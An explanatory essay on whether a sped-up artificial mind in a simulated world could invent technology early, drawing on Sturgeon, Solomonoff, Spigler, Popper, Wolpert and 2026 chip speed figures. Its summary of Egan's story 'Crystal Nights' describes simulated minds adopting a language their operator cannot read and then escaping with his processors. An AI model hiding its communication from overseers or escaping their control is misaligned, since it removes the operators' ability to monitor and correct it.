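# Could an AI mind run in fast-forward invent technology we can use now?

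## What is being proposed, and where does the idea come from?

The fast-forward proposal is to get future technology early by building an artificial mind with broad understanding, placing it in a simulated world, running both faster than real time, and copying out whatever the mind invents. If a hundred years of research took one year on the computer, people outside would gain a century of inventions in that year. Science-fiction writers have explored the idea since the 1940s, and computer scientists have argued about parts of it since at least the 1980s.

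The proposal depends on four parts. The mind has to be a program that can do research across many fields, the kind of system known as artificial general intelligence (AGI). The simulated world is software that computes the results of the mind's actions, such as what two chemicals do in a flask or where a loaded beam cracks. It may be as crude as a video game or far more detailed. Both the mind and the world have to run fast, so that many hours of thinking and simulated events take place in one hour outside. Finally, people outside need a way to read out the results as formulas, drawings or instructions they can follow.

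### Three versions of the proposal

In the simplest version, a fast mind starts with a library of what people already know and only thinks, without a simulated world. This version suits mathematics and software, since a proof or a program needs little besides thought and computing.

A more ambitious version gives the fast mind a simulated laboratory, where it can build an engine, watch it fail and build another. Its inventions are useful only to the extent that simulated matter behaves like real matter, so the quality of the simulation matters as much as the quality of the mind.

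The third version is a replica world, a simulation meant to reproduce our own society and its actual future. Its operators would run the copy ahead to, say, 2060, look at what the copied engineers had invented by then, and build it now. Only this version involves predicting our future. A battery that a fast mind designs in a simulated laboratory is useful whether or not anybody would have designed it by 2060. People easily confuse the three versions because the inventions always seem to come "from the future", but in the other two a fast worker makes them in the present.

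### How to measure the speed

An accelerated mind is an artificial mind that does more thinking per hour of clock time than a human does. Its speedup factor is its subjective time divided by clock time. A mind that does thirty days of thinking in one day has a speedup factor of 30.

The real-time ratio of a simulated world is the number of simulated seconds that pass per second of clock time. According to Spigler's *The Temporal Singularity* (2018), people play Atari games at 15 to 60 frames per second, while a learning program on an ordinary desktop computer can run them at thousands of frames per second. A game made for 60 frames per second has a real-time ratio of 50 when it runs at 3,000. The ratio can also fall below 1. If a computer needs an hour to simulate one second of a detailed physical process, the ratio is 1/3,600.

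The mind's speedup factor can differ from the world's real-time ratio. If the factor is 100 and the ratio is 10, a simulated reaction that lasts one hour takes six minutes of clock time, but the mind experiences a ten-hour wait. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) worked through the possible combinations. If mind and world speed up equally, their interactions do not change, and only an outside clock shows a difference. If only the mind speeds up, it has more time to reflect on each observation but receives fewer of them. Hutter expects the extra reflection to improve decisions, but thinks there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with little information.

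It also matters whether the simulation receives real data after it starts. A closed run receives none. If its operators load everything chemists know on 1 January and run it for 100 days at a real-time ratio of 10, they get 1,000 days of simulated research based only on what chemists knew on that date. An open run alternates with real experiments, and the operators feed the results back into the simulation. One day of simulation followed by nine days in a real laboratory, repeated ten times, also takes 100 days. It yields only 100 days of simulated research, but gives the mind ten chances to discover its errors.

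### From Sturgeon's island to Egan's crystal

Theodore Sturgeon's story "Microcosmic God" appeared in *Astounding Science-Fiction* in April 1941, and Moskowitz (1968) reprinted it in *Microcosmic God and Other Stories*. Its hero, a biochemist named Kidder, is impatient with how slowly people make discoveries. He would like to travel ahead in time and "skim the surface of the future", but cannot. He considers speeding up human minds, but finds no way to do it. So he breeds a new race, the Neoterics, who are three inches long and produce a new generation every eight days, and he learns from them.

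Kidder's creatures, the Neoterics, do their trial and error hundreds of times faster than people. They match mankind's mental attainments in 200 days, while people took about 6,000 years to discover science and 300 more to put it to work. That is roughly 11,500 times faster, much more than "hundreds", and Sturgeon explains their advantage by saying that they had Kidder to guide them. His guidance is brutal. To get a strong aluminium alloy, he lowers a huge plunger onto them at four inches a day and leaves them little besides aluminium oxide and electric power. When their pillars stop the plunger, he takes one away and analyses it. The Neoterics live in sealed rooms full of real matter, so the pillar already works in our world when Kidder picks it up, but an invention made in a simulation might not.

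Computers entered the argument with Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, an essay on what happens when machines join the research that makes machines cheaper. Ray Solomonoff took computing costs to halve about every four years. If artificial computer scientists came to equal the human ones in number, he reasoned, the community would double and the halving time would drop to two years. He put this into two equations:

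dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, set to 1 at the start; x is the computing power that a dollar buys, also set to 1; and R is the yearly spending on machines. The constant A, about 0.173, makes x double every four years if the community stays at its starting size. More researchers make computing cheaper, and cheaper computing buys more researchers. Together the equations give

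dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Growth therefore rises with the square of the community's size, and c becomes infinite after a finite time. With R = 0.1, where a year's spending at starting prices buys machines worth a tenth of the original community, that time is 11.11 years. It is 4.62 years with ten times the spending and 21.51 years with a tenth of it.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail near that point, and settled for an estimate that the scientific community would be at least 100 times larger after about 11 years. He asked readers to picture a hundred years of inventions, from relativity and airplanes to lasers and digital computers, arriving in a single year. His model contains no simulated world, and no term for the time it takes to run an experiment or build a factory. The gain comes from adding researchers, and he assumed that their work would keep lowering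 costs at the same rate per researcher as before. He admitted that, for technologies nobody had yet discovered, this assumption was a matter of faith in past performance.

He also expected such machines to predict the results of social action, an idea closer to the replica world than to the simulated laboratory. But he saw this as difficult because people may react to a published prediction in ways that make it false.

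In 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky restated the argument in terms of faster minds rather than more numerous ones, in a passage that Hutter quotes. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The intervals add up to four years, after which the speed would be infinite.

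Around the same time as Solomonoff, K. Eric Drexler discussed automated engineering in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book mainly about building things molecule by molecule. The Foresight Institute pointed to that discussion in *automated engineering with genetic algorithms*, which reported an early example. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had used genetic algorithms, programs that breed and select candidate designs, to search billions of combinations of factors in a diesel engine. The resulting designs burned less fuel and polluted less. This was simulated trial and error on a problem people had chosen, and it involved no general mind.

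Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, attributed the speed to simulation. Natural selection tests an animal by letting it live or die, so "the world acts as its own simulator". Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. The comparison is suggestive, but a simulation is only as good as the understanding of the world it is based on, and people needed a good deal of contact with the world to form theirs.

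*Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008), a work of fiction, combines all four parts of the proposal. The blog reviewer Aaron (2009), in *Aaron's Story Recommendation of the Week*, called it a modern updating of "Microcosmic God", which it clearly resembles. A billionaire named Daniel Cliff uses his extremely fast optical processor to evolve crab-like creatures, the Phites, in a simulated world called Sapphire. An AI researcher he tries to hire objects that the field is "in a maze, not a highway", where speed alone leads nowhere, and that evolution would make the creatures suffer. He goes ahead without her, and the Phites come to think millions of times faster than he does.

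Read-out is the first thing to go wrong. The Phites improve their own brains and adopt a language that Cliff's software cannot decode, even with Sapphire frozen and six months of work by linguists, so he has to recruit a Phite as an informant. Sapphire also has a simplified game-world physics, and studying it would teach the Phites nothing about real atoms. Cliff therefore gives them a device for experiments on real matter, with a vacuum chamber, lasers, samples of every stable element and a microscope with fifty thousand movable tips. In the terms used above, he turns a closed run into an open one. Within a day the Phites have caught up with human particle physics. Astronomy is out of reach because even pointing a telescope would take far too long by their clock. They then escape into a universe they have made and take the processors with them. Cliff is burned and gets no technology. Egan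 noticed that much of the difficulty lies at the boundary between the simulation and the outside world, though a story is not evidence about what would happen.

### Spigler's Temporal Singularity

The fullest non-fiction statement of the proposal comes from Giacomo Spigler, who was working at the Biorobotics Institute in Pisa. His title plays on the "technological singularity", the hypothetical point at which self-accelerating progress runs away. Spigler argues that a simulated society could improve the computers it runs on, and so run ever faster, until thousands or millions of years of civilisation pass inside while very little time passes outside. His argument goes roughly like this:

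1. **Engineers build AGI.** This is an assumption. Spigler saw no strong reason against it, but granted that nobody knew whether it was possible.
2. **They run the same program on a faster computer.** The mind then gets more thinking done per hour of clock time. This comes close to being true by definition, so long as the faster machine really does speed up that program.
3. **They put the mind in a simulated environment that also runs fast.** The outside world would hold a fast mind back even at moderate speedups. Game-playing programs already train this way. Spigler assumes that a world rich enough for research can run fast too, and that it need not copy physics perfectly.
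4. **They add agents until the group can compete with teams of human experts.** He calls this the minimal simulation, and the Temporal Singularity is by his definition the moment when somebody starts one. His estimate of 10^18 to 10^21 operations per second assumes that the simulated environment costs next to nothing to compute.
5. **The society designs better algorithms and better computers, which make it run faster, and the cycle repeats.** Here he assumes that progress compounds, so that even a small lead over ordinary research may be enough to start the runaway.

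Spigler's proposal could work even if no one in the simulation became more intelligent than a human. This is its main departure from the usual singularity story, in which each generation of machines is more intelligent than the last. The simulation also does not need to copy our universe and society. Spigler considers such copies a tiny fraction of the possible uses of simulation, and perhaps a wasteful one. His agents may even know that they live in a simulation, which would be hard to hide from them because they need to know a great deal about the outside world to invent things that work there.

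The argument is most vulnerable at the cycle in its last step. A society cannot speed itself up by building a faster computer inside the simulation, since the real machine underneath still does all the computing. Hutter therefore thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible for a virtual society on fixed hardware, even one that improves its algorithms. In his scenario, the inhabitants send blueprints out, and real factories make the machines. If design took no time, but each new generation of computers took a year to manufacture and was twice as fast as the last, speed would double once a year for as long as engineers could keep that up. That growth would be dramatic, but the intervals between doublings would not shrink as they do in Yudkowsky's version, so there would be no singularity.

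Spigler concedes much of this. He writes that the simulation will always depend on the external world for maintenance, manufacturing and experimental data, which may limit both the final speedup and how quickly it grows. He suggests alternating simulated work with real tests, and having the society plan the outside work to waste less time. He adds that even fairly low speedups could be highly beneficial. That claim is far more modest than a million years of civilisation in a moment, and it could well be true even if the runaway never happens.

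## Can a discovery be known before it is made?

One logical objection to getting technology "from the future" is that if people could know a future discovery today, it would already be today's discovery. The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave the best-known version in 1957. He was arguing against historicism, his name for the view that history follows laws that let social scientists predict its course, with Marxism as the leading example.

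### Popper's argument

Popper had worked out most of his case by 1935, but thought it showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he claimed to have refuted it since then on strictly logical grounds. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the five steps of the refutation:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
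2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development on which to base such predictions.
5. So historicists have a mistaken aim, and historicism collapses.

Few people would dispute the first premise. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates how it leads to the third step with the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth and limited resources would cause mass starvation. The starvation did not come, because people learned to grow more food, manage land better and control births. Malthus had no way of knowing what they would learn.

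The rest of the argument depends on the second premise. Popper found it convincing in itself, because if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He admitted this was not a proof, but said he had worked one out elsewhere. The proof appeared in *The Open Universe* in 1982. Its conclusion is that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

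A small example shows the idea behind Popper's long, formal proof. Suppose a machine will finish a calculation on Friday, and on Monday its owner asks it to predict the answer. If the machine goes through the same steps at the same speed, it gets the answer on Friday, too late to be a prediction. If it finds a shortcut and gets the answer on Tuesday, it has made the discovery then, and Friday's calculation will only repeat it. Either way, the machine has the answer only once it has worked it out. Popper applied the same conclusion to whole societies of predictors that exchange their results, so a civilisation can't know its discoveries before it makes them either.

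In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that anyone who predicts an invention in full has already invented it. He imagined two people talking in the Old Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it. MacIntyre had in mind inventions that need a radically new concept. The forecaster could have predicted, without inventing anything, that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads, but nobody could have built a cart from that prediction.

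Popper accepted that some social prediction is possible. An economist, for example, can test a theory by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Popper's argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them. New technology is a very clear case of that influence, so if the argument is sound, it should apply to the fast-forward proposal, or at least to some version of it.

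### Is the argument sound?

In Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, David Gordon argues that the second premise is true only by definition. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean what people will know later and do not know now. Nobody can then have any of it now, but the definition doesn't show that any exists. Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question he doesn't know the answer to. The professor's reason is a truism, and the class might still get every question right.

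Gordon also objects that even if people can't know every important development in advance, they may know some of them, and the fall of capitalism might be one. He doubts that Marxists know capitalism will fall, but he thinks Popper's argument gives no reason why they couldn't.

I think Gordon is right that we can't show by logic alone that there are surprises ahead. But he also says he would bet that things nobody knows now will influence history, and the record of past surprises makes that a very good bet. The fast-forward proposal already assumes such surprises, since there would be no reason to run the machine if people knew everything it could find. So the truism that nobody yet has what is still undiscovered is enough for the proposal.

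In *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, Lagerspetz (2004) reconstructs Popper's argument and defends it against some of its critics, but contends that the argument is itself based on a weak form of historicism. Somebody could arrive at that view because the first premise is a general claim about what drives history, and Popper needs it to stay true in the future. This is awkward for Popper's campaign against historicism, but it doesn't affect whether an engineer can have a blueprint before anybody has drawn it.

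### Forecasting that, when and what

A forecaster may claim to know that somebody will make a discovery, when they will make it, or what it will be. These claims need very different amounts of knowledge. Gordon mentions that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a television set, so they could foresee that somebody would make the discovery without knowing what it would be.

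People can often say what they want an invention to do, which gives them some idea of what will be invented. The Adam Smith Institute's essay *Future Inventions* accepts Popper's conclusion but adds that human wants steer research, so listing desirable inventions may make them more likely. One item on its list is a low-energy desalinator that works by osmosis. Existing desalinators use a lot of energy and clog up with sludge, and the essay says that doing better will take new membrane technology. With this specification, a chemist knows what to look for and how to recognise success, but still has to invent the membrane.

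Dates are harder to predict. Solomonoff assumed that computing costs would halve about every four years, a forecast that required no knowledge of the chips that would bring the costs down. Such trends can hold for decades when many people are working on many small improvements. The date of a single discovery is harder to predict than a trend. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem after it had gone unproved for more than three centuries. The forum post *Refuting longtermism with Fermat's last theorem* says that he could not tell whether he was moments or many years away from the proof, and that he was perhaps at his most despairing when he was closest. If the person doing the work can't judge how close he is, an onlooker will probably struggle to as well.

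David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a follower of Popper, separates prediction from prophecy in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Zender's reading notes summarise a prediction as a conclusion from a good explanation and a prophecy as a claim to know what nobody can know yet. Deutsch holds that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when the creation of new knowledge will significantly affect it. One of his examples is the physicist Albert Michelson, who announced in 1894 that physicists had already discovered the more important fundamental laws and were very unlikely ever to replace them. Physicists developed relativity and quantum mechanics within the next few decades.

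Deutsch gave Walker another example in the podcast interview *Against Bayesianism*. Somebody forecasting energy production in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, since physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could supply energy. If somebody had magically told the forecaster about nuclear power, he might have concluded that fossil fuels would fade by the middle of the century and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. He would have been wrong again, because he would not have foreseen the environmental movement that turned people against nuclear power. So knowing about one discovery in advance isn't enough to forecast the society that makes it.

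On Deutsch's account, even the predicted orbit of Mars holds only if nobody acquires both the knowledge and the wish to move the planet. The prediction is still a good one, because only an extreme change in human affairs would upset it.

I accept the distinction but not everything Deutsch concludes from it. The forum post *David Deutsch on how to think about the future* reports a talk in which he called the use of probability in such cases invalid. But people who fund research have to choose between projects, and most would rather fund a slightly better battery next year than a working time machine. That preference amounts to a rough but reasonable judgement of probability. Deutsch's objection is stronger for discoveries that need ideas nobody has had yet, because a forecaster does not know what to assign a probability to. He also applies the rule to himself. When Walker asked about a passage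 on humans achieving immortality within a few lifetimes, Deutsch answered that if he had written it as a dated forecast, it was a prophecy and he should not have put it that way.

### Two laboratories on the same path

None of this stops a faster researcher from getting to a discovery first. Suppose two laboratories start work at the same moment, with the same knowledge, the same equipment and identical artificial researchers. They follow exactly the same path, including every blunder, but everything in the fast laboratory happens 1,000 times as quickly. On day 1,000, the slow laboratory will arrive at a recipe for a better battery. The fast laboratory gets there after

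1,000 days ÷ 1,000 = 1 day

Halfway through that first day, nobody has the recipe. The fast researchers have done 500 days of work and may be on the wrong track. By the end of the day they have the recipe and test results that support it, and they can hand it to a manufacturer. They found it by working very quickly, and no information has travelled back from day 1,000. The recipe would be just as good if the slow laboratory had never existed. The early discovery looks like foreknowledge only when compared with the slow laboratory's date.

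If the fast laboratory keeps its discovery secret, it can correctly write down on day 1 exactly what the slow laboratory will find on day 1,000. This is consistent with Popper's proof, which concerns a predictor's own future results, because the fast laboratory is forecasting another laboratory's result and already has the recipe. Popper's extension of the proof to societies of predictors also holds, because the society containing both laboratories made the discovery on day 1 and did not know the recipe before one of its members found it.

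If the fast laboratory publishes, its forecast about the slow one fails, because the slow researchers will read the recipe on day 2 and move on. On day 1,000 they will discover something else, or nothing. Popper called the effect of a prediction on the thing predicted the Oedipus effect, after the prophecy that led Oedipus's father to abandon him and so helped to bring about the father's death. The effect would be a nuisance to a historian forecasting the slow laboratory's work, but it does no harm to someone who wants a battery.

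An even faster laboratory, running a million times as fast as the slow one, would have the recipe in about 86 seconds. It could then predict what the other two would find, but only because it had made the discovery itself. However many laboratories there are, the first to find the recipe has to do the work without being told the answer.

The history of invention has many looser examples. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, a chapter on inventions that several people made independently, notes that John Napier and Henry Briggs usually get the credit for logarithms, although Joost Bürgi had invented them three years earlier. Bürgi invented his own logarithms first, which is different from foreseeing Napier's. An accelerated mind would be in the same position relative to human engineers, perhaps with a much longer lead.

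Some of Popper's followers reject the idea that faster hardware would give such a lead. The forum post *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* argues that hardware speed doesn't directly determine how fast a mind creates knowledge. It says that people don't use their brains to the full, and that more often bad ideas hold them back by blocking better ones. An artificial mind could have the same trouble. This is a good reason not to expect a faster mind to be wiser. But in the two laboratories, the fast researchers have the same bad ideas as the slow ones and get over them 1,000 times sooner. If a prejudice delays the slow laboratory by 200 days, it delays the fast one by less than five hours. A prejudice that neither laboratory ever gets over will stop them both, however fast they work.

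So Popper's argument doesn't rule out the two simpler versions of the proposal, the mind that only thinks and the mind with a simulated laboratory, because both produce their results by doing the research. Logic can't settle whether a real machine could run 1,000 times as fast, or whether its simulated tests would give accurate results for batteries.

### Nobody can know beforehand what a run will yield

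Popper's argument does rule out a list of the machine's inventions before the run, which a buyer would very much like to have. If the list had enough detail to build from, the run would be unnecessary, and a vaguer list ("a better battery, a cure for some cancer") would only state hopes. The operators might have good reasons for those hopes, such as steady progress on earlier runs or a proof that physics allows such a battery. They could then estimate their chances, much as the backers of an ordinary laboratory do.

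It would be just as hard to know when to stop. Suppose a mind with a speedup factor of 100 has spent a year of clock time, or a century of its own time, on the desalinator's membrane and has found nothing. It could be a day from success or looking for something that doesn't exist. Wiles's case suggests that the mind's own confidence would be weak evidence. The operators could set a budget in advance or run several minds on different approaches, which would help them manage the uncertainty but not remove it.

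The operators also could not approve each invention before the run, because the designs would not exist yet. They could ban whole subjects, such as poisons, but a discovery in a harmless subject may turn out to have a dangerous use. They could check a design in detail only after the run had produced it, though they could still do so before anybody builds it.

### Why a replica world would not show our future

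The replica world is much harder to get right than a simulated laboratory because it must also reproduce our history, or at least the part that leads to the inventions of 2060. For now, we will assume that the operators have all the computing they want. This sets aside how much computing the copy would take, and the possibility of computational irreducibility, which would mean that the outcome could be reached only by computing every step.

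The operators would still need to know the state of our society on the day the copy begins. The relevant facts include researchers' half-formed ideas, unpublished failures, private quarrels over funding, and the contents of millions of freezers and notebooks. No instrument can record most of this, so the operators would have to fill the gaps with plausible details they made up. The resulting society might be convincing but still differ from ours.

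Chaos makes the gaps worse. In a chaotic system, two states that start almost the same drift apart, and the difference between them grows exponentially until they have nothing in common but the general pattern. If an error of size e₀ doubles every T days, then after t days it has become

e(t) = e₀ · 2^(t/T)

and it reaches a size E that spoils the forecast after

t = T · log₂(E/e₀)

The length of a reliable forecast grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy of the starting data. Suppose, for illustration, that errors double every two days. Data that are 1,000 times as accurate would then extend the forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days. Errors would double about 6,200 times between 2026 and 2060, so a forecast that long would need a starting error smaller than one part in 10^1,800, which is far beyond any conceivable measurement.

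The weather can affect inventions by changing who is alive to make them. Small things like the weather determine who misses a train and who meets whom, and so which children people have. An engineer who is 30 in 2060 will be born in about 2030. A copy of our world that starts in 2026 and drifts even slightly from it will soon contain different children, so its young engineers of 2060 will be people who never exist here.

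Research also depends on accidents. As the story is usually told, Louis Pasteur found that weakened germs can protect against disease because he had injected some chickens with a weak culture of cholera. They fell ill but recovered, and were later unharmed by a fresh culture that should have killed them. In a copy of nineteenth-century France where the first culture was a little stronger, the chickens would have died and the vaccine might have come later. Popper believed that the world is not fully determined by its past. McDonough describes his contrast between clocks, which run in a regular and predictable way, and clouds, which keep changing shape. Popper thought that even clocks might be somewhat cloudlike. If he was right, perfect data on the starting state would not be enough to predict what follows, because the same start could lead to different futures.

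Kelly's chapter offers the best defense of the replica. Photography, the typewriter and the electric telegraph each had several independent inventors. If one had died young, another would probably have produced the invention, so a replica with different people in it might still arrive at many of the same inventions. I find this fairly persuasive for near-term inventions, where many people have the same parts available and want the same thing. The argument is weaker over several decades, because each invention then depends on earlier ones and the differences accumulate. Selection is also a problem, because a list of inventions that several people made is weak evidence about those that only one person ever thought of, or those that nobody has made but somebody easily might have.

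Finally, the operators want to use what they see, which would make our history diverge from the copy's. Suppose they see a battery in the copy's 2060 that makes energy storage cheap, and they build it in 2027. We would then have cheap storage 33 years earlier than the copy did. Solomonoff's worry that people may react to a published prediction applies fully here. In McDonough's example, capitalists could read Marx's account of capitalism's internal faults and change their practices to prevent the revolution he had predicted.

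To allow for this, the operators might put the replica machine into the replica. The copied operators would then look at a copy of their own and build what they saw, and that copy would need a machine too, with no natural end to the series. A forecast of a single number, such as a price, can sometimes account for how people will react to it, because there may be a number that stays correct after it is published. A forecast of a new invention can't do this, because if the operators learn the full design in 2027, it can no longer be first discovered in our world in 2060.

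The people using the replica may not mind this, as long as the battery works. But then they have used the replica as an elaborate simulated laboratory, and most of the effort of copying our society exactly was wasted, as Spigler suspected it might be.

### Wolpert's theorems

The difficulties with a replica described so far are mostly about data and accidents. David Wolpert, working at NASA, asked whether a computer in a universe without those difficulties could be guaranteed to predict everything. He proved that it could not in *Computational capabilities of physical systems* (2001), and extended the result from prediction to observation and memory in *Physical limits of inference* (2008). His proofs do not rely on chaos or quantum chance, and they hold even for an infinitely fast computer.

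In the 2008 argument, a predicting device has a setup, which covers the question its users ask and the data they feed in, and a conclusion, which is either yes or no. Both can vary across the possible histories of the universe. The device can answer a yes-or-no question reliably if some setup makes its conclusion correct in every history where it has that setup. No setup works for the question "Will your conclusion be no?", because concluding yes makes the right answer no, and concluding no makes it yes. So for every device there is at least one question about the universe that it cannot answer reliably.

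Suppose users can set up each of two devices in any way they like, whatever the setup of the other. They could then set the first to give the same answer as the second, and the second to give the opposite answer to the first. The devices can't both succeed, so two such devices cannot each be guaranteed to predict the other, however fast they are. One may still be able to predict the other, which fits the example of the two laboratories, where the fast one predicts the slow one but not the reverse.

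The theorems apply to a device that is part of the universe it is asked about and that must be right in every possible history that fits its setup. They therefore rule out a machine that is certain to answer every question correctly. They permit a machine that is right about eclipses, chemical reactions and most other things, and they don't rule out one that is right nearly all the time. They also place no limit on a machine that only has to work out a useful design.

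No amount of computing could therefore make a replica world an infallible guide to a future in which it plays a part. But the question it fails on is contrived, and a replica that failed only on such questions would still be extremely accurate. Missing data and the exponential growth of small errors would ruin the forecast long before the limits in Wolpert's theorems mattered.

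## How fast, and for how long, can an artificial mind think?

The example of the two laboratories assumed a 1,000-fold speedup. A real machine could think that fast only if its hardware allowed it, and the value of the extra time would depend on how long the machine could work before its mistakes accumulated.

### Why clock rates mislead

A typical neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor's clock, the signal that paces its steps, ticks a few billion times a second. The clock is around ten million times faster, but an artificial mind would not necessarily think faster than a human by the same factor.

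Milan, in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes a well-known passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined more modest factors. At 10,000, a mind could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The sums are about right, since a thousand years divided by a million is just under nine hours. (Bostrom's fast mind also watches a teacup fall for several hours. A one-metre drop would take about 75 minutes of its time.)

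The trouble is that a tick and a firing are very different amounts of work. Some 86 billion neurons work at once in a brain, while one processor core does perhaps ten small operations per tick. Suppose a mind needs 10^16 operations for each second of thought, the figure Spigler used. A core with three billion ticks a second would then need

10^16 ÷ (3 × 10^9 × 10) ≈ 330,000 seconds

or nearly four days, to think for one second. Its clock is ten million times as fast as a neuron, but the mind runs 330,000 times slower than a person. Engineers can make up the difference only by running a great many processors together, and then the time it takes to move data usually matters more than the clock.

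A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Moving data between memory and chip is the bottleneck for large models on graphics chips (GPUs), according to *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), an article from the chip maker Cerebras. A model with 31 billion weights of one byte each fills 31 gigabytes. A chip that reads 22 terabytes a second, about the rate of Nvidia's new Rubin GPU, can read all the weights roughly 700 times a second, so it can write about 700 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic is. Engineers can partly get around this limit by having a small model predict several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks all at once.

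Another way round is to keep the weights on the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips that does this. Each chip holds only about 500 megabytes, so a model with 31 billion weights needs around 62 of them, and a signal takes 350 nanoseconds to get from one chip to the next. If every token had to pass through all 62 in turn, the transfers alone would take 22 microseconds, limiting output to about 46,000 tokens a second.

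The speed of light limits how quickly a mind can respond as a whole, because signals take time to travel between its parts. Takahashi (2023) makes this point in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, and puts the human brain's response time at about 100 milliseconds. To respond as quickly by its own clock, a mind running a million times faster would have to do so in a ten-millionth of a second. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so the mind would have to fit in a large room.

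Packing the chips closer together shortens the delays but makes the heat harder to remove. Chips already slow down to avoid overheating. Igor Arsovski, the Nvidia vice president who presented the Groq rack, said that spreading the heat evenly across each chip improved performance by 10 to 11%.

### How fast current models write

The fastest independently measured speed in these accounts is 3,431 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measured this in 2026 on the Groq rack running Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small Google model. The rack was serving one request at a time, which gives the highest speed per user. Nvidia's own demonstration reached 10,996 tokens a second on the same model, though Arsovski himself described that figure as self-reported.

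In February, the start-up Taalas claimed a higher speed of 17,000 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024 (Willison, 2026). Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) gives the figure as 16,960, from a chip drawing about 200 watts. Taalas gets this speed by building the model's weights into the silicon, so anything beyond a small adjustment to the model requires a new chip. That would be a serious handicap for a mind that is supposed to learn from centuries of research.

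More capable models are slower. Digital Today reports that Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) advertises up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 14 times its standard speed. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's most intelligent model when the company announced the service in August.

A token is about three quarters of an English word, and adults read silently at about 240 words a minute. The table uses these figures to convert the speeds.

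| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of human reading speed | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 34,000 | 140 | company |
| Kimi K2.6 | 981 | 44,000 | 180 | independent |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3,431 | 154,000 | 640 | independent |
| Gemma 4 31B, demonstration | 10,996 | 495,000 | 2,100 | company |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16,960 | 763,000 | 3,200 | company |

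These multiples aren't speedup factors. They are too low in one respect, because they compare the models' writing speed with human reading speed, and people write far more slowly than they read. But they may be too high in other respects, because a model may need pages of written reasoning to reach a conclusion that an expert sees at a glance, and much of what people think never becomes words. The multiples also don't account for quality. Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip produces text 23 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would be a poor choice for designing a battery.

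The writing speed also excludes the time a model spends reading its instructions or waiting for other programs. Er's article gives some figures on this, although they come from the vendor's own tests. GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode wrote 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But it finished Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, only seven times as fast, in 11 hours and 11 minutes against 78 hours and 27 minutes. The two models may have written different amounts per question, so it is better to compare GPT-5.6 Sol's own two modes. On a benchmark of office work, Ultrafast mode completed the tasks 5.6 times as fast as standard mode. If it really was writing 14 times as fast, the gap would be explained by about 12% of the standard-mode time being spent on something other than writing.

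### A thousand years in a week

Spigler imagined thousands or millions of years of civilisation inside the machine. Even the low end of that range, a thousand years in one week, needs a speedup factor of

1,000 × 365.25 ÷ 7 ≈ 52,000

A language model writing at 52,000 times human reading speed would produce about 280,000 tokens a second. That is 80 times the speed Artificial Analysis measured for Gemma and 370 times what OpenAI advertises for GPT-5.6 Sol. Building more data centres wouldn't close the gap, because each token depends on the ones before it. A mind at this speed would also wait six years of its own time for an ordinary program that takes an hour to run.

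The total amount of computing is a separate problem. Spigler assumed 10^16 operations per second for one mind at normal speed, and assumed that the requirement grows in proportion to the number of minds and to their speed. For 1,000 minds, which is a small research institute, that gives

1,000 × 52,000 × 10^16 ≈ 5 × 10^23 operations per second

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, ranked Colossus 2 first in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), at about 946 megawatts. Current AI chips do very roughly 10^15 low-precision operations a second per kilowatt of data-centre power, so Colossus 2 should manage about 10^21 a second. The institute would need around 500 data centres of that size, and about as much electricity as the whole United States uses on average. Colossus 2 alone could run two of the minds at full speed, or all 1,000 at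 a factor of 100, which would give each mind about two years of thinking in a week.

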